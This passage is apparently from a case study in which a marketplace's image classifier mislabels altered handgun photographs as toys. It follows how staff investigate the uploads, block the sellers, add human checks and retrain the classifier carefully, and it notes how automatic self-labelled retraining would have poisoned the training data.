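Three mistakes do not prove an attack, since the classifier has missed guns before. Staff therefore search the upload records and find that both accounts submitted hundreds of near-identical photographs during the previous week. The search also flags a toy shop. Staff hold new listings from all three accounts while reviewers check the photographs. The reviewers find the other 28 handguns, and the two sellers are blocked. The toy shop had photographed each product from many angles, and its listings go live four hours late.

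Other sellers may be using the same trick, so staff now check every photograph that the classifier labels as a toy. That is about 360 photographs a day, which takes two hours at 20 seconds each. The checks catch guns mislabeled as toys, whether an attacker or the new camera caused the mistake. After two weeks without another altered photograph, staff go back to checking a random sample.

They also prepare to retrain the classifier for photographs from the new phone, because further labelling shows that it gets 10% of them wrong. People label 3,000 of these photographs in about 17 hours, using no more than ten from any account and none from the blocked sellers. The new classifier has to do as well as the old one on photographs from older phones and recognise the saved handguns. Staff run the two side by side for a week before switching, and keep the old one in case they need to go back.

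If the marketplace had retrained automatically on Tuesday's photographs, using the classifier's own labels, the new classifier's training data would have included 31 handguns labeled as toys. If it had blocked the new phone, it would have refused 720 photographs that day, none of them altered.
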